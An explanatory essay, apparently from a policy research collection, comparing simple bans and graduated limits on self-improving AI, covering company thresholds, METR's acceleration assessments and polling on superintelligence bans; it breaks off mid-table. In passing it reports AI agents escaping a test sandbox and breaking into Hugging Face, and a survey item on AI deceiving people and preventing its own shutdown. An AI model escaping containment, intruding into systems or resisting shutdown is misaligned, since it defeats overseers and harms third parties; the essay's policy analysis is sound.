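# Simple Bans on Self-Improving AI: Public Understanding, Political Support and Drafting into Law

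## What would a simple ban on self-improving AI forbid, and what are the alternatives?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), already do this to a considerable degree. Both expect benefits from it, but both have also warned that it could weaken human control, because if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, people may no longer understand those successors or have time to react to them.

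Campaigners, legislators and AI companies have proposed two kinds of rule for self-improving AI. A simple ban forbids an activity or a kind of system outright and can be stated in a sentence. A graduated limit sets requirements that tighten as a system's measured capability, autonomy or risk rises. Supporters of simple bans argue that these bans are easier to explain, legislate and defend. Testing that argument requires knowing what a ban would forbid, which is hard to settle because self-improvement comes in degrees.

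### From borrowed code to an unattended successor

At the mild end, an engineer asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and pastes them into a file. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes the company's staff working like this between 2023 and 2025. If the file helps to train the next model, this meets the definition, though few people would call it a machine improving itself.

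Further along, people hand whole experiments to agents, which are AI systems that run code and carry out long tasks on their own. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is better evidence that agents can run a research loop than that the loop produces methods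 a company can use.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system builds a more capable successor with little or no human input. Writers differ on how much human input the term allows. Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that works "fully autonomously", whereas Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, allows "little to no help from humans". The difference matters for drafting a ban because, under the narrower definition, a company could avoid the ban by having one engineer sign off on each training run.

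Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, not by how it was made. The term usually means AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, though statutes and polls define it differently. Bans on superintelligence often restrict self-improvement too, as a precursor, so that regulators can act before a superintelligence exists. Nobody has built one yet, and a regulator who waits to test a finished system can act only after someone has broken the ban. Favaro and Clark describe a possible future in which AI systems build their successors, the pace of progress depends on the supply of computing power, and people are mostly left with oversight. The step from a lawful system to an unlawful one might then take less time than an inspection.

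A simple ban on self-improving AI would forbid even self-improving systems that were never going to become superintelligent, but it would not stop human researchers from building a superintelligence without self-improving AI.

### Two prohibitions

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on an early one-sentence rule against self-improvement in Beijing in March 2024. They were meeting for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risk, and the rule was on their list of "red lines". The rule in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve this and help with it. The scientists added that this includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the rule covers successors as well as copies. On the second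 day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI.

The exception for human approval and assistance is broad. A company whose engineers approve each training run and help carry it out has supplied both, so on an ordinary reading the Beijing rule forbids only self-improvement that runs unattended. The scientists did not specify whose approval counts, whether a regulator's, a board's or that of the engineer doing the work. A stricter reading rests on the words "be able to". On that reading, a model that could improve itself if left alone violates the rule however closely people watch it, and somebody has to test what it could do. The scientists seem to have expected such testing. They asked governments to register models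 above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, wanted developers to carry the burden of proving that no model would cross a line, and called for methods to "operationalize" the lines before the risk became real.

The other prominent text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, does not mention self-improvement. The institute, a campaigning nonprofit, released the statement in October 2025, and it has gathered 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until there is both a broad consensus among scientists that developers will proceed safely and keep the result under control, and "strong public buy-in". In the preamble, superintelligence means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all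 cognitive tasks".

Strictly speaking, the superintelligence prohibition is a moratorium, because it includes terms for ending it. Those terms are far from being met, and campaigners can still state the proposal briefly. The Beijing rule is also conditional, but looser, because any qualifying human can lift it for a single project, whereas the superintelligence prohibition can only be lifted for everyone at once. Legislators have since tried to draft prohibitions of this kind as statutes, in the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a British bill, both from September 2026.

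Favaro and Clark argue that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Both texts partly specify the first two, but neither names an adjudicator. Nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus or what would count as buy-in.

### Two sets of thresholds

The most detailed graduated limits are ones that companies have set for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats AI self-improvement as one of three tracked risks, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The April 2025 version sets two levels for self-improvement.

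OpenAI rates a model High when its impact equals giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. OpenAI then requires stronger security controls, but development continues. A model is rated Critical when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. One sign of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

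The top step of this graduated scheme is therefore also a short prohibition. It differs from the campaigners' bans in its threshold and in who can lift it. OpenAI can end its own halt by writing a standard and meeting it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result, but outsiders have no vote.

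*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an AI safety forum, criticizes the Critical level on three grounds. First, the speed test is met too late, since roughly three years' worth of progress could occur before then. Second, OpenAI certifies its own compliance. Self-improvement was the only tracked category in the documentation for its GPT-5.5 model without an external evaluator. Third, nobody can measure whether the threshold has been reached, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or stated how long "several months" is. The third objection is the strongest, and it also weakens the first. Three years of progress at five times the normal speed takes about seven months, so the three-year estimate holds only if "several" means about seven.

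The essay's proposed remedy is a halt once an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, maintains the standard measurements. The proposal would be far easier to check than OpenAI's wording if these tests could measure a two-month horizon, but they can't yet. Two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, and METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, which it placed at the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure.

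Anthropic sets its own threshold lower, at a sustained twofold acceleration of progress attributable to AI. By late 2026, a company may already have crossed that threshold, while a fivefold acceleration was still some way off.

### The work already under way

Favaro and Clark report that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much Claude speeds up research. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

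In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure of whether people or AI are in charge of the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Raj explains the scale in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

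*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. These ratings call for some caution, because a different rater might well have put the boundary between collaborating and leading somewhere else. The choice of rater is less likely to explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided that Anthropic applied the same method in both months.

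OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The trade publication Help Net Security noted that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

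All of these are companies' accounts of themselves. METR provided a partial check in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

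Set against the two companies' thresholds, a speed-up of 1.9 is nowhere near five and very near two. Whether it satisfies a twofold test depends on how much of it belongs to AI. If AI supplied barely half of the extra speed, its own contribution comes to a factor of about 1.5. If AI supplied all of it, the factor is 1.9, and the upper part of METR's interval lies well beyond two. People who have studied the matter closely do not agree on a verdict:

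- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and of Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold already. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
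- Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy, as ETV Bharat recorded in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This is an awkward result for graduated limits. The threshold is a number, the evaluators had exceptional access, and the answer is still "plausible".

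It is also awkward for simple bans, because human researchers remained in control throughout the period METR studied. Much of the acceleration came from their use of models as research assistants, which the Beijing rule would have allowed. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The same objection applies to any ban that forbids only the unattended loop. A ban wide enough to stop the acceleration would have to cover supervised agents and perhaps coding assistants, and therefore the way Anthropic produces most of its code.

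A defender of the narrow ban can reasonably reply that its purpose is to keep people in charge rather than to slow research, and that companies can accept it without dismantling anything because none has yet crossed the line it draws. The second point holds only until a company crosses that line, and METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

### Three separate claims

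The case for simple bans combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a simple ban is easier to explain, because the public can tell from hearing the rule what it forbids. The second is that it is easier to legislate, meaning that parliaments can more easily find a majority for it and then find definitions that a court can apply. The third is that it is easier to defend once passed, when companies ask for exemptions, officials reinterpret terms and a new government considers repeal.

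Any one of these can hold while the others fail. Most people could repeat the Beijing rule after hearing it once, but a legislator who wanted to enact it would have to decide whose approval counts, and that decision could make the rule longer or lose votes for it. OpenAI's fivefold test would confuse most voters, but a legislature might still pass something like it with little opposition because few people outside the industry would take an interest. A ban on the unattended loop might pass easily now, while no company reports running one, and meet serious opposition only when a company can run one and make a great deal of money from it. Conversely, a ban that barely passes after a long public fight may leave behind organised supporters who later keep it in place.

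## Do people understand a flat ban better than a graduated limit?

People can repeat a rule without understanding it. They understand a rule about AI if they can say what it forbids, sort cases into allowed and forbidden, and recognise a breach when they read about one. To compare understanding of the two kinds of rule, a researcher could show half of a sample a flat ban and the other half a graduated limit, then ask everyone to say what their rule forbids, sort the same list of cases, and decide whether a few invented news stories describe a breach.

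A fair comparison needs two rules of roughly equal length. The flat ban here is "no AI may build its successor". Under the graduated limit, the developer must meet stricter safety requirements once AI has doubled the pace of AI progress and kept it doubled, which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

### Trying out the two rules

The flat ban is six words long, and most people could restate it a week later. The graduated limit also fits in a sentence, but to restate it, people have to remember a number, a baseline and a consequence. If they forget the baseline, the point from which the doubling is measured, they will describe a different rule.

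Sorting cases is harder under both rules, as a few examples show.

| Case | "No AI may build its successor" | Stricter requirements once AI has doubled the pace |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer pastes a chatbot's code into the program that trains the next model | Allowed, on most readings | Depends on the developer's overall pace |
| AI agents design and run every experiment on a question that people chose | Unclear | Depends on the developer's overall pace |
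| Agents design and train the next model, and an engineer approves each run | Unclear | Depends on the developer's overall pace |
| A system trains a slightly better successor with nobody involved | Forbidden | No stricter requirements if the overall pace stays below double |
| People direct all the work, and AI assistants triple their pace for a year | Allowed | Stricter requirements apply |

A flat ban is clear at either extreme of AI involvement in AI development but unclear in the middle, where Anthropic and OpenAI already work. Two people could know the ban's exact wording and still disagree about whether Anthropic was breaking it.

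The graduated limit's threshold applies to a whole research programme, so a single case usually can't be sorted. Even a person who understood the rule completely would have to answer "it depends" for most of the table. This would lower the graduated limit's score on a sorting test, and reasonably so, because ordinary people meet rules through single cases.

People would also recognise a blatant breach of a flat ban more easily than a breach of a graduated limit. If a newspaper reported that a model had designed and trained its successor over a weekend while the office was empty, most readers would see at once that the company had broken the flat ban. Under the graduated limit, passing the threshold is lawful as long as the developer meets the stricter requirements. Establishing a breach therefore means showing both that the pace of progress passed the threshold and that the developer didn't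 meet those requirements. Even the first may be impossible to show, as the disagreement over Anthropic's own threshold illustrates. However, the flat ban would lose its advantage if an engineer had clicked "approve" on the Friday evening, because readers would then have to decide whether that counts as a person building the model.

### Easy and hard issues

*The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, a 1980 paper by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, divides political issues into easy and hard ones according to how much they demand of voters. An easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has been on the political agenda for a long time. A hard issue requires voters to work out what a policy would do and whether they want the result.

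Carmines and Stimson tested the distinction on survey data from the 1972 US presidential election, with racial desegregation as the easy issue and withdrawal from Vietnam as the hard one. People who chose a candidate based on Vietnam tended to be politically sophisticated. Those who chose based on desegregation were no more sophisticated than people who did not vote on issues at all. They concluded that easy issues draw a gut response, which needs no particular knowledge.

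An issue can be easy in their sense even if nobody understands the policy. A gut response may be enough to win votes for a simple ban, but people need to understand the rule if the campaign promises that the public can spot breaches of it.

A ban on self-improvement meets only part of the definition. The slogan is symbolic enough, but the ban forbids one way of building AI as a means to the end of keeping people in control of it. To see the point of the ban, voters have to accept that the means serves the end. They need less persuading to see the point of a ban on superintelligence, since it directly names what they fear.

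Neither ban has been under discussion for long. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Films may have given people some earlier familiarity with the subject, but 8% named robots or science fiction as the first technology that came to mind, while about three in ten named chatbots. It isn't obvious what "building a successor" would mean to somebody who thinks of AI as a chatbot.

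All this makes the self-improvement ban a hard issue that campaigners can word as an easy one.

### What Americans know about self-improving AI

Most Americans rate their knowledge of AI as moderate. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults in March how much they knew about AI, 14% chose "a great deal", 31% "a good amount", 34% "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". More people report having heard about AI than knowing much about it. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 76% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

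Self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know about AI. In the autumn of 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute and asked them which of 16 things AI could already do. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Most people knew that AI could recommend films and could not feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew that it could deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. People who claimed advanced knowledge tended to hold views like those of the low scorers.

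The same survey contains the most direct evidence on self-improvement. Bryson Gillette distinguished expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, from superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Few respondents thought the first would lead quickly to the second, even though they read in the description of superhuman AI that many AI researchers expect the transition to take perhaps months or even weeks, because expert-level systems could accelerate their own improvement.

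*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's own summary, reports that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Taken at face value, the typical respondent expected about three years between the two. That would give legislatures time to react, but the usual argument for banning self-improvement in advance is that they may not have that time.

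When asked, people do say they dislike the idea of self-improving AI. Bryson Gillette found that 59% considered systems improving without human permission a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. That was the lowest figure among six risks, though the highest was only 64%. It was 69% among people who scored high on the test of what current AI can do, and 49% among low scorers. But few people seem to connect this worry with a sudden jump to superintelligence.

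Another belief makes the ban's central idea harder to understand. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", about a third disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Someone who firmly believes this will find it hard to imagine an AI building a successor on its own initiative. They might still imagine a company ordering it to, and a well-worded ban would have to make clear that it covers this case too.

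Events may be changing these beliefs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals before and after the details emerged. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from AI company leaders did not persuade conservatives in the earlier round that catastrophic risks were plausible. In August the moderators described the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and they began to compare it with *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

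Engagious credits the story with a sizable persuasive effect. But the groups were small, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, including an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which probably prompted some of the film references. The result also concerns escape and deception, and a person can be frightened by an AI that breaks into a company without understanding what it would mean for an AI to design its successor.

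### Opinions on a law that never existed

People can know little about an issue and still give pollsters an opinion on it. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati told local residents that some people wanted to repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and asked whether they agreed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion, as the team reported in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* in 1980. The share fell to roughly one in ten or lower when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter. The Washington Post repeated the question nationally in 1995 without first asking this, and 43% gave an opinion.

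Bishop and colleagues found that these people's answers were related to general dispositions, such as trust in government, which they used to make sense of an unfamiliar question.

People who have never heard of recursive self-improvement can still answer a survey question about it from their general feelings about AI, which in the summer of 2026 favoured restriction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 39% of respondents expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years and 18% positively, while 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Opinions formed on the spot would therefore tend to inflate support for any restriction, probably more so for graduated limits, because even fewer respondents know what a capability threshold is. A "not sure" option identifies some of the people who are guessing, but asking beforehand whether they have an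 opinion identifies more.

There is some evidence that broad attitudes to AI are firmer than this comparison suggests. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their expectations about AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two interviews, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Their answers about how often they used AI correlated at 0.66, so their expectations were almost as stable as their reports of their own behaviour. But Annenberg measured general expectations, and a person can be steadily pessimistic about AI without having a settled view on a rule about successors.

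### "Forbid" and "not allow"

The choice of verb also affects answers. In *Experiments in Wording Questions: II*, published in 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg asked one sample of Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a matched sample whether it should allow them. In the first sample 46% said it should forbid them, and in the second 62% said it should not allow them. The two answers amount to the same policy, yet "not allowing" had 16 points more support than "forbidding".

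Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and discussed it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches by then, but a large gap remained. The gap was smaller and less reliable for more concrete subjects, such as X-rated films and cigarette advertising. Bregje Holleman pooled the later experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, and found that the asymmetry held on average but varied greatly between studies.

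In 1986 the psychologists Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested that indifferent people say no to both "forbid" and "allow" because both sound like deliberate acts, and they don't want to commit to either. They therefore count as opponents of a ban when asked about forbidding and as supporters when asked about allowing.

This effect is likely to appear in polls on AI bans, since many people have only weak views on the subject. A pollster who asks whether government should "forbid" or "prohibit" self-improving AI will probably record less support for a flat ban than one who asks whether companies should "be allowed" to build it. The size of the difference is hard to guess, because a gap measured in 1940 on a question about political speeches may not carry over to AI.

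Real poll questions often mix harsh and mild wording. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the option labelled "Ban" would make systems more powerful than today's "illegal for the time being". In the next sentence, companies would "only be allowed" to build them after research had proved them safe. The option also covered greater capability however it was achieved, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about a ban on self-improvement in particular.

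### The off switch

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", a simpler demand than any ban. Of those surveyed, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Hardly anybody could have misunderstood the aim, which is to let people stop a dangerous system.

The content is another matter. As the institute acknowledges in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its question specified no mechanism, and the report describes three places where one could sit:

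- Upstream, governments could control access to the specialised chips that AI systems need, for example through licensing.
- Midstream, a company could cut off customers' access to a model, restrict what it can do, or apply graduated corrections that stop short of shutting it down.
- Downstream, operators could cut the power, the network or physical access to a data centre.

These are very different laws. Chip licensing requires a regulator with authority over an entire supply chain, while cutting the power requires little more than a circuit breaker and someone authorised to use it. One version of the midstream control is itself a graduated limit. The question also didn't specify who may cut the power, on what evidence, or whether the shutdown has to reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If it does, shutting down one data centre would achieve very little.

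The 86% figure is still good evidence that voters want people to keep the final say, and a legislator could fairly cite it for that purpose. But it isn't evidence that voters support any of the three mechanisms, because an opponent of chip licensing could be among the 86%.

"No AI may build its successor" has a similar problem, though a somewhat milder one. It names an act, so some cases clearly fall under it. But people give "build" different meanings, much as they do "off switch."

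### When the government calls all AI "super intelligence"

Campaigners who use the word "superintelligence" for their ban now have a further problem, because President Trump wants to use nearly the same term for all artificial intelligence. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States should stop calling the technology artificial, because the word makes it "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order, announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

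Donald Trump's order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms. Existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition and assess whether it should replace the one for AI.

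So the federal government now uses the word for everything from a photo filter upwards. The White House has applied it to America.gov, a portal that answers plain-language questions about public services. Campaigners and researchers use nearly the same word for a system that does not yet exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act days before the order. Common Dreams reported that they define superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

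The order has little legal effect on such a bill, because a statute's own definitions govern its terms. The law could become less clear if Congress later enacted a second definition under which "super intelligence" means all AI. The more immediate damage is to the slogan "ban superintelligence", because someone who has just renewed a benefit with the help of the government's "super intelligence" may think the slogan means switching that service off. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out this clash between the official and scientific meanings as soon as Trump had signed the order.

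The new name may change few minds about regulation. *Appendix C* of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an experiment that varied the wording between "AI", "robots" and "AI and robots". The change made no difference to whether people thought the technology needed careful management. However, those labels all referred to roughly the same thing, whereas "superintelligence" now has two very different meanings. The name might even backfire on the administration by making ordinary software sound more dangerous.

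A ban on self-improvement avoids most of this, because it can describe what it forbids without using the word. In a federal document, "No AI may build its successor" becomes "no SI may build its successor," which has the same meaning.

### Explaining a graduated limit by analogy

Defenders of graduated limits can answer much of the above by pointing out that people usually understand complicated rules by comparing them with rules they already live under, rather than through their details. Few patients could describe the stages of a clinical trial, but most know that a company has to test a new drug before selling it.

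The comparison with drug regulation is popular. About three-quarters of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68% chose a formal safety review, described as similar to the one for new drugs, and 20% chose light-touch oversight. The analogy may have contributed little, because 65% preferred required to voluntary review in a question that did not mention drugs. The AI Policy Institute did not randomise the wording, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

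Familiarity with AI seems to affect which approach people support. When Bryson Gillette ranked the approaches by support, drug-style regulation came first among people who scored high on the knowledge test. Among low scorers it missed the top three, and an immediate pause until developers prove safety came second. One would expect this if the blunter rule were easier to grasp for people who know little about AI. But 39% of low scorers also supported unrestricted development, a high figure for this survey. Respondents rated each approach separately, so some may have agreed with both, much as Bishop's respondents gave opinions on the fictitious Public Affairs Act.

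Defenders of a graduated scheme can also present it as separate measures. The conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures, such as government tests for risks and a duty to report incidents. But specific details can change opinions as well as clarify them. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), respondents were sceptical of AI in war when the questions were abstract, yet a plurality supported its use after reading that it had helped the military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. That description stressed speed and success, which helped persuade them.

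The drug analogy is particularly weak for self-improvement. Drug regulators mainly protect the people who will take the drug, so the decisive moment is before it goes on sale. An AI system that helps build its successor does so inside the company, possibly months before the public can use either of them. Someone who reasoned carefully from the analogy would conclude that internal use is harmless until release, which is wrong for the activity the rule is supposed to control.

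A drink-driving limit is a closer comparison. Almost everyone understands the law, even though it sets a numerical threshold and few drivers can tell exactly when they have crossed it. People understand it because the police can test drivers with a breathalyser and because the limit comes with a flat slogan, "don't drink and drive". A graduated limit on AI self-improvement could adopt a similar slogan immediately, but there is no equivalent test for whether a developer has crossed it.

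Drug approval has the same two layers. American law forbids companies to sell a new drug without approval, and officials handle the details of trials, doses and side effects. The public can repeat the first layer, a flat ban with a condition for lifting it. If that is why people find drug regulation easy to understand, the analogy supports opening an AI law with a simple prohibition, even when most of its other rules are graduated.

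## How many people support a ban, and does support hold when safety standards are offered?

Roughly six or seven people in ten support banning superintelligence or pausing advanced AI when pollsters offer no alternative. If safety standards or a slower pace are also options, between two and three in ten pick a halt as their first choice. Most of those who prefer standards would still choose a ban over no rules.

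### Questions about a ban alone

A single-proposal question asks whether people support or oppose one policy, without offering an alternative. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Common Dreams reported support of 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans, which is high for a bill from two left-wing politicians.

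The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Voters who want only one of these policies may still support the package, and others may reject it because they dislike one part. The 68% therefore doesn't show how many people want each part. Common Dreams doesn't report the exact question or whether voters heard an argument against the bill, so it is hard to tell how firm the support is.

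In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, conducted by Bryson Gillette, 64% of respondents said superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 30% chose "never". If the Data for Progress voters hold similar views, fewer than half of the 68% would have chosen a permanent ban if a conditional one had also been offered.

In a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, according to the Future of Life Institute. At least 37% must have supported both, although developers can't pause and continue slowly at the same time. Because respondents rated each policy separately, we can't tell which of the policies they would accept they would also choose over the others.

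Bryson Gillette also ran the most recent of these polls, questioning 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The question was about companies' conduct rather than a law, and people can oppose that conduct without wanting to make it illegal.

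British opinion looks similar. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and TIME published the results the following month. The survey found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI, while 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

Support was at a similar level in 2023, when 63% of Americans supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but these figures suggest there was no large rise in support for a ban between 2023 and 2026.

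### Questions that offer something else

Quinnipiac University gave American adults four options for how AI companies should handle the pace of development. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would speed up, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News similarly summed up its own September poll by saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

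Some polls measure concern about speed without mentioning a halt. In an Associated Press and NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). When Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful and rapid development, eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). A person who wants a ban and a person who wants somewhat stricter testing could give the same answer to either question.

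The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, with "not sure" as a third option. Respondents preferred safety standards, meaning mandatory requirements that let development continue if companies meet them, to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, and standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

Democrats and Republicans had the same order of preference. Democrats preferred safety standards to a ban by 64% to 26%, and Republicans by 69% to 18%. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, even Republicans chose the ban, by 56% to 24%.

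The table below puts the main results side by side. Quotation marks show a pollster's own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Alternatives offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | 2023, US adults | Ban smarter-than-human AI | None | 63% support |
| AI Policy Institute, via Public Citizen | 2023, US voters | Preferred pace of AI development | Speeding up | 72% slow down |
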